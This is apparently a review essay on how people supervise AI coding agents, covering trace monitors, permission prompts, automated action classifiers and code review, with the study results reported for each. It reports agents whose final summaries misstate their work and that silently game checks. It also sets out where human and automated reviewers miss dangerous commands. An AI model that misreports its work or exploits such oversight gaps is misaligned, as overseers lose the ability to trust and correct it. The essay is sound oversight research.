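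The order of the information may matter too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers the same facts about an agent's work, either as a chronological log or in a layout that connected the earlier steps to the consequence of what the agent was about to do. Reviewers let through 32.5% of harmful actions with the log and 24.2% with the other layout. After adjustment, the second layout did 7.9 points better, but with 20 people per layout, the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

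### Choices that the agent doesn't report

People who find the trace too long may read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message covered about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A summary has to leave most things out, but the messages were no more complete in sessions where the user later had to correct the agent.

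The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. This could worsen the problem of reasonable-looking processes, because readers would see a tidy account of the intended steps when that account was least accurate. However, the study didn't test human readers.

The full trace often contains a clue that something is wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs included earlier evidence that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In principle, a second AI could search the trace for such evidence and show it to the user.

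Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a monitor that looks for important choices an agent made without telling the user. A program groups the trace into units, each of which connects a request with the agent's actions and response and links back to the original record. A language model then reads these units, picks out choices that the user should check and cites the evidence.

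The researchers tested the monitor on 100 coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only what came before the objection. Depending on the language model, it cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions, compared with 34% to 55% when the model read the original trace.

Sun and colleagues also tried the monitor on five research tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, an apparent improvement came from training on samples taken from the validation data. In another, a connection test had passed by reusing a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the monitor and in none without it. However, these were selected examples, and Sun and colleagues did not run an experiment on whether users catch more errors with the monitor. A list that leaves out an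 important choice might even reassure users. Two people in the third Magentic-UI study worried that a short list of assumptions was missing something, but other users may not.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows a long research project as a tree of the directions an agent pursued, postponed or rejected, with its reasons. The fourteen researchers who tried it reported that they understood the agent's decisions better and had less work to do than with a standard chat interface. Those ratings don't show whether the researchers would catch more errors.

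The evidence is better for showing people what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with some statistical training estimated an answer to a research question, saw an AI's analysis of the data and then revised their estimate. For one question, they saw a single analysis, whose result was always the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For another, they saw three or all nine of the results, with the choices that led to each.

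The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (result shown − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 10, sees 30 and ends at 20 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. Showing several results lowered the weight by about 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41). People rarely thought of alternatives without help. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model that the analysis could have used.

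This experiment closely matches the aquarium problem, where the agent's price could be right for some families and wrong for the one that asked. It doesn't measure overreliance the way the other experiments do, because every analysis was defensible. It probably shows the benefit at its largest, since people who saw one result always saw an extreme one, and the alternatives came from human experts. A real agent would have to decide for itself which alternatives were worth showing.

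When people saw several results, they took about 138 seconds longer and found the task more mentally demanding. Showing nine results instead of three had a smaller and less certain effect on their estimates, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen alternatives may be a good compromise.

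## Permission prompts in coding agents

A permission prompt lets a person stop an agent before it acts, whereas a trace shows what the agent has already done, which is too late if it has deleted a database. Coding agents need this check because they run commands on the programmer's computer. A command can erase files or send passwords to an outside server without changing the code, so someone who reads every line of the finished program may never find out.

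How often prompts appear depends on the product and its settings. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before running commands, editing files, or reading files outside the folder where it started. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and asks before it leaves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI as an illustration. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720, about one in 14, would each have interrupted someone for approval.

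Most of these prompts give people little to judge. They show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and a short command can start a long script that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. (Some reports involved both.)

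### Habituation to earlier warnings

Security researchers studied similar interruptions in web browsers and phones long before coding agents existed. They found that people habituate to these interruptions, responding less the more often they see them.

People don't ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Warnings about malicious websites were almost always correct, and people clicked through only 9% to 23% of them. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appeared because a harmless site was badly set up. Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate error fastest and most often. Firefox users clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings, perhaps partly because Firefox saved their exceptions and didn't show the same warning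 again.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students who installed and ranked phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers had told them not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had used a quiz to check that they understood. Students saw about five permission screens a day, over a third of which contained a forbidden permission.

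At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, they rejected 55% if the screen had always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing. The rate fell even though they still knew the rule. In a companion experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention partly recovered overnight.

*The Fog of Warnings* describes three further experiments, in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings that looked similar. The same could happen with coding agents, whose permission prompts often look much the same whether the command lists files or deletes them.

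### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands its automated classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, would have stopped.

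People blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, or one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands.

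Part of the reason is that people did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it caught, probably because some commands looked less alarming than others. A more attentive reviewer could add much more, and one who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would raise the total to about 96%.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, people who clicked faster may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

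Anthropic's figures also can't show whether the testers became less able to recognise danger or just less willing to refuse, because Anthropic didn't report how often they rejected harmless prompts. In normal use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate throughout, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. But if their rejection rate for harmless prompts fell from 3% to 0.5%, being less willing to refuse would explain the whole decline.

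### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that automated review would become the default. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), agreed that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks by outsiders.

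The testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. In one of the older browser studies that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. The 13.6% may therefore understate how careful programmers are with their own files. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made the testers more careful than usual.

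A bigger gap in the trial is that it didn't compare false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, but it would have been useless. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is somewhat reassuring, because it reports that the classifier at that time blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. But the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those 52 were in the test because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes stop a real problem at the prompt.

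Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model rated how much harm each session had caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

This comparison wasn't randomized. People chose how to run their agents, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, and 10 sessions of each kind contained serious harm, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

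### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, but the gap could have other causes.

Most commands are harmless, so someone who read every prompt carefully would still approve nearly all of them. In the OpenAI snapshot, an automated reviewer checked all 720 requests to leave the sandbox and approved 713, or 99%. A 97% approval rate is therefore weak evidence of inattention, and the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command are much better evidence.

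A plan also gives people more to object to. If someone judges each step as they would a permission prompt and objects to 3% of steps, they will reject about 39% of 16-step plans, assuming the objections are independent.

People may also reject a safe plan because they want something different, and a plan is easy to change before the work starts. By the time a permission prompt appears, they have usually accepted the general approach, and refusing may stall the agent. Frequent rejection also doesn't mean that people reject the right plans. In the experiment on everyday tasks, people trusted faulty plans as often as sound ones.

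The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped seeing most prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### A game with many threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a public browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats. The average player missed one threat in three, whereas Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven.

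Players knew they were looking for threats and had no other work to do. Threats were also common, and people tend to miss rare ones more often. The two results are compatible because people can recognise many dangerous commands when that is their only job, but fail to notice one while working on something else.

Some of the players' success came from blocking more commands overall, including safe ones. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that deletes old build files. At work, refusals like that would keep interrupting the agent for no benefit.

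The kind of threat made a large difference.

| Threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players approved one threat 64.7% of the time, more than any other. It was a familiar-looking command that ran a script, which sent data to an outside server. The prompt showed only the harmless-looking name. The log just above it displayed the script's contents, but most players either didn't read them or didn't see the danger.

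Some commands had no answer that was right for everyone. Players split almost evenly on whether to let the agent read a settings file in which some programmers store passwords and others don't. The computer's owner would know whether the file held passwords, but a player, or a tester working in someone else's environment, could only guess.

### How programmers decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

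These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully. Of the 16 AI agent users asked similar questions in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

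In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents checked a request more carefully if it involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so if it was unexpected. Interviewees also considered whether an action fitted the task and whether they could undo it. Checking selectively is a sensible way to save attention, but it works only if a dangerous request looks risky or out of place, which the script in the browser game did not.

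Deadlines and the number of prompts also affected how closely people read the requests. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review permission prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

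Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy use could explain part of the gap, since heavy users may hear about more problems and also see more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish a cause, but it gives reason to doubt that warning people about incidents will make them read prompts.

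If people click "allow" out of fatigue, their clicks are a poor guide to what they want. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against systems that treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. The interface in *Options, Not Clicks* limits the damage from a fatigued click by tying each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary. In the study's ordinary interface, the same button gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

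Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped requesting permission but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still avoiding what they had refused. A prompt that let people rule out a whole approach, instead of a single action, would make it clearer what a refusal covers.

Users who approve fewer actions may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started stepping in when something looked wrong. That can work when an agent is drifting from the task, but not when it runs a single destructive command that takes a second to finish.

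### Replacing prompts with automated review

Anthropic and OpenAI now both let users have an AI answer most permission prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as editing project files go ahead immediately. A classifier checks the rest by comparing the agent's proposed action with the user's messages. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

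Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

Automated review removes nearly all of the interruptions. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of 720 requests. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so users answered three prompts instead of 720.

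The reviewers still make mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer blocked about 90% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Yan notes that in AmPermBench, an independent test, automated systems also missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The test's 128 requests were deliberately vague about what the user wanted. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out that when requests are vague, blocking an action that turns out to be harmless may be reasonable.

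Anthropic said switching to auto mode substantially improves safety for people who had turned off all checks, but is "arguably a regression" for those who had carefully checked every action. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People will then see far fewer prompts, and a larger share will concern something risky. That should reduce habituation, but it may not make people strict enough. In Yan's experiment, people still approved nearly half of the overreaching requests that automated review had passed to them, and 43% let the assistant read private messages it didn't need to see.

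## Accepting code that passes its tests

When a coding agent finishes a task, someone has to decide whether to keep the code. The easiest evidence to use is a set of automated tests, which run the code on prepared inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Tests catch only the kinds of error their author thought of. An error that causes no failed test or warning is called a silent defect.

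*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents repaired code from two security datasets and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one run in six. Neither the tests nor a language model's review was enough to catch them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, work through six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function and put it straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and run hidden tests. They could move on only once the tests passed, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

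The researchers controlled what the agent wrote first. For a function that works out what each member of a club owes, the versions were:

| Version | What the function does | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Adds approved charges, subtracts refunds, ignores cancelled charges | Pass |
| Silent defect | Ignores refunds as well | Pass |
| Visible defect | Returns an empty result | Fail, with a comment that exposes the problem |

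Each person completed a round of three tasks, one with each kind of code, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed a second round with new tasks. Because the same people worked under every condition, differences in skill between people can't explain differences between the conditions. The researchers also varied the order of the conditions and which tasks came in which round.

Finding the silent defect in the billing function takes a particular test. The two versions differ only in this:

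correct total = approved charges − refunds

faulty total = approved charges

If someone enters an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled one of $30, both the correct and the faulty version return $50, so this sensible test of a real requirement doesn't expose the mistake. A charge of $50 with a refund of $50 does expose it, because the total should be zero and the faulty version returns $50. A person could also find the mistake by reading the code.

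### How far people got

People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing function, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task from the activity logs, their messages to the agent and the tests they wrote.

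| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed slightly fewer. In two thirds of the failures, they never tested a specific requirement. Many had asked the agent to check its own work or to "handle edge cases", which left the agent to decide what might be wrong. An interface that encouraged specific tests might help these people, but it wouldn't help those who had the wrong result on their screen and misread it.

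Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence and activity as evidence of review

Here, neither asking programmers how confident they are nor looking at what they did is a good way for an organisation to find out whether they really review an agent's code.

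People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. The problem may begin with people misjudging how they review code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and respondents said that their own reasoning mattered more than tests when they approved AI-written changes. But one of Dissanayake's participants described assuming the solution was correct once the tests had passed.

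Activity logs are also a weak measure of review. One that counted any action beyond running the required tests would have recorded a review in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%). Typing speed and cursor movements didn't distinguish people who fixed the defect from those who didn't. Those who fixed it spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking, but a log would show that time as idle.

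They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap reflects more than time spent checking it. Time is also a poor guide to success across tasks, since people spent 8.7 minutes on the class-merging function, which almost nobody fixed, and 6.1 on the billing function, which most people fixed.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better than asking how confident they were. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough. The ratings were also a poor guide to which people were more thorough than others.

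Eye movements did not reliably predict who would fix a defect, and heart and breathing measurements did not predict it at all. Self-reported effort can also differ from measured effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of 20 developers reading code, AI help changed a reaction-time measure of workload but not the developers' questionnaire answers.

### The task after a visible failure

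Participants readily identified faulty code when the tests failed. It is unclear how much the failed tests helped, because the defects in that code were also cruder. Anyone who ran the billing function and got an empty result would have known something was wrong, even without a failed test.

Across all the tasks, a visible failure apparently didn't make people more careful with what came next. They fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. The result was different when the researchers looked at how soon after the failure the silent defect came.

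| Position of the silent defect | People | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the visible failure | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

(The two rows add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, which doesn't quite match the published 40%.)

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's attention and a single success dulls it again. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after they adjusted for task difficulty. But the 9% comes from 11 attempts by six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Even if the attempts were independent, one success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 41%.

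The explanation also doesn't quite fit the numbers. If attention rose after a failure and then wore off, people should have returned to their usual rate of about 39%, but their rate fell far below that. Much of the gap seems more likely to be chance, though a success straight after a failure may be especially reassuring. The 39% figure isn't a clean baseline either, because everyone had already seen a visible failure before the second round.

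### Why people improved between rounds

People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of the time), but their checks seem to have improved. The checks produced evidence of the defect in 42% of tasks in the first round and 57% in the second, although that rise could be due to chance. People improved more clearly at recognising the defect once they had exposed it, which they did in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

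Between the rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. One participant, who had expected to do well on all three, learned that one solution had failed and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". By the second round, participants had also had practice with the interface and this style of problem. Every group saw the results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement, because people had to find and fix the defect, not just reject the code.

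If feedback caused the gain, it may be hard to reproduce at work, where nobody tells reviewers about a silent defect a few minutes after they approve the code. The feedback also didn't noticeably lower people's confidence, which went from an average of 4.17 to 4.09 on the silent-defect tasks.

### What a passed test is evidence of

For the person reading the code, a passed test works like a confidence display that gives every passing piece of code the same score, so it can't show which piece to check. Suppose that correct code always passes. Then

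chance that passing code is right = a ÷ [a + (1 − a) × m]

where a is the share of all the agent's code that is right and m is the share of wrong code that passes. In the experiment, a was one third and m was one half, so code that passed on the first attempt was right only half the time. With a better agent (a = 90%) and better tests (m = 20%), the figure is about 98%. Either way, running the same tests again can't change it, because all the remaining defects have already passed them. Only a check of something new can.

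A failed test gives people a reason to check the code and some idea of where to look. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said they didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". An interface could also give people a reason to check by showing what the tests don't cover. In the billing task, a line reading "refunds: not tested" would have pointed to the defect. Without such help, one participant noticed that the supplied example never tried mixed upper and lower case, and found the defect by testing it. Dissanayake and colleagues propose highlighting untested requirements but haven't tried it. There is reason for caution, because people who saw green ticks in the Magentic-UI study were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

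*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) goes further and proposes that the agent choose evidence to suit the task, such as a written summary of how a program handles missing data or a picture of a finished web page.

Another proposal is for people to review short statements about the code, such as assertions, instead of the code itself. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models from 2022 and 2023, had written for simple functions. The programmers correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a tendency to accept. They were equally confident about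 the correct and the wrong assertions.

One of these functions returns the items that two lists share, without repeats. The wrong assertion for it fails when an item appears twice in the first list, so the fault, like the one in the refunds, shows up only if someone tries the right example. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the wrong assertion realised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

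Adding a comment that described the assertion in plain English didn't significantly improve people's judgements, even when the comment was exact. Comments that left out a condition made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99). People's accuracy with these comments was 54%, against 63% with no comment, but it was significantly lower only than their accuracy with exact comments. Comments may also affect whether people use code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) found in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* that AI-written comments influenced how closely 173 programmers' solutions followed the AI's code, whatever the programmers' expertise.

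Dissanayake's participants let three in five silent defects through, but the 28 they fixed had all passed the tests, so human review can catch defects that tests miss. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, which provides no real assurance, and that coding agents should do the inspection instead. But the evidence from security repairs suggests that a language model's review can't be relied on to catch such defects either.

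### Labels, reasons and new layouts

Some review tools now mark code that an AI helped to write. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who knew that code was AI-generated searched and verified more, and repaired it better. It also warns that such labels may lose their effect once nearly every change carries one.

In some companies, disclosing that code was written with AI may already make no difference to how reviewers rate it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code in late 2025, with randomly assigned notes on whether the author had used AI. The notes changed neither the engineers' ratings nor the number of comments they left, though some engineers may not have noticed the notes.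 Of these engineers, 98% used AI to write code themselves. The same code got better ratings when a label said its author was a senior engineer. The study did not compare how many of the planted bugs the engineers found.

Labelling code as AI-generated may also make reviewers spend longer on it without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, all of it written by humans but some of it labelled as AI-generated. People looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for one 25-line passage. Many said they had also read it more thoroughly, but the jumps between the points where their eyes rested were no shorter, whereas closer reading would have shortened them. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 people used this prompt in their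 review, so the extra time might have been useful. The researchers didn't measure whether people found more faults.

An AI reviewer's reasons can change decisions more than a label does. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people with programming experience nine proposed code changes, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it. The recommendations always matched the project's actual decisions, so any disagreement with them counts as underreliance.

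| Shown with the change | Underreliance | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 33% | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 11% | 3.77 |
| The same, with explanations attached to lines of code | 23% | 3.99 |

People trusted the most detailed version most but agreed more often with the version that gave plain reasons, although the difference in agreement wasn't significant after correction. Because of an error in the random assignment, some of the differences may come from the particular changes people saw. The AI was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the detailed explanations would have helped people reject bad advice or made it more convincing.

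Designers are also changing how the code itself is displayed. *CG-Diff* (2026) groups changes by which functions call which, and *Rasoi* (2026) shows changes to a program's structure as diagrams. Neither has yet shown that it helps people find more defects. The seven developers who tried *CG-Diff* were told beforehand that the study was about how they made sense of a change, not how many issues they could find.

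## Why laboratory results change when people supervise agents

Most of the experiments on explanations, confidence displays and forced thinking asked people to judge one recommendation at a time. Supervising an agent differs in at least six ways, and each could change how many errors people catch.

| | Typical recommendation experiment | Agent work | Evidence that it affects error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
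| Error rate | A fifth to a half of outputs are wrong | Serious errors may be rare | Experiments on visual search; an inference for agents |
| Skill | The AI is about as good as people, or somewhat better | The AI may be much better than its reviewer | One large experiment on single questions |
| Goal | The experimenter fixes it | It becomes clearer or changes during the work | Interviews and small user studies |
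| Steps | Each case is separate | Later steps build on earlier ones | Records of agents' work; an inference for reviewers |
| Right answer | There is one | There may be several | Small user studies and a simulation |
| Reviewer | Has nothing else to do | Has other work | Interviews, workshops and one trial with professional testers |

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and usually measure it with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

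*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The effect was not reliably smaller for radiologists and security officers than for novices. The smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

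Effects similar to those in picture searches also appear in tasks closer to checking an AI's work. In *You shall not pass*, people checking for fake identity documents made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, matches or mismatches, even when that kind made up 20% of the total. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock AI drew boxes around possible targets. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter.

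A worked example shows why rare errors push people towards approval. Suppose a reviewer stops 70% of an agent's bad actions and 10% of its good ones. That is a sensitivity of about 1.8, the same as when people approved every action in Yan's experiment. If b is the share of actions that are bad, then

share of stops that are justified = (b × 0.7) ÷ [b × 0.7 + (1 − b) × 0.1]

For 1,000 actions, this gives:

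| Bad actions | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 233 | 67 | 78% |
| 1 in 20 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.7% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling bad actions from good ones in every row. But when one action in 1,000 is bad, they interrupt the agent needlessly about 143 times for each bad action they stop. If a needless stop wastes a minute, interrupting is worthwhile on average only if preventing a bad action saves more than 143 minutes. When one action in three is bad, the threshold is only about 17 seconds.

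A reviewer who starts approving more readily may be responding sensibly to how rare bad actions are, but they will also miss more of them. If the reviewer raises their threshold for stopping an action until they stop only 1% of good actions, they will stop only about 30% of bad ones, and 97% of the actions they stop will still be good.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if only one rating in 1,000 had been wrong, about 0.4% of their objections would have been justified. They also seldom acted on their doubts, and revised their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

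The strength of the prevalence effect with agents is uncertain. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled put targets in 2% to 5% of trials, so a rate of one in 1,000 is outside the range they mainly tested. Thresholds also shifted about one standard deviation further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. People supervising an agent often see at once that a stop was needless but may never learn that they approved something harmful. This uneven feedback should encourage approval, but that is an inference from the search experiments. With no feedback, people in some sorting tasks do the opposite and start counting more borderline cases as the rare kind.

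A higher threshold may not fully explain the misses either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. The two explanations are hard to separate because someone who stops looking and reports nothing will find fewer targets and also raise fewer false alarms.

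### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well, which gave people a fair chance of correcting it. This test becomes less realistic as AI improves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked how much people can add when the AI is clearly better.

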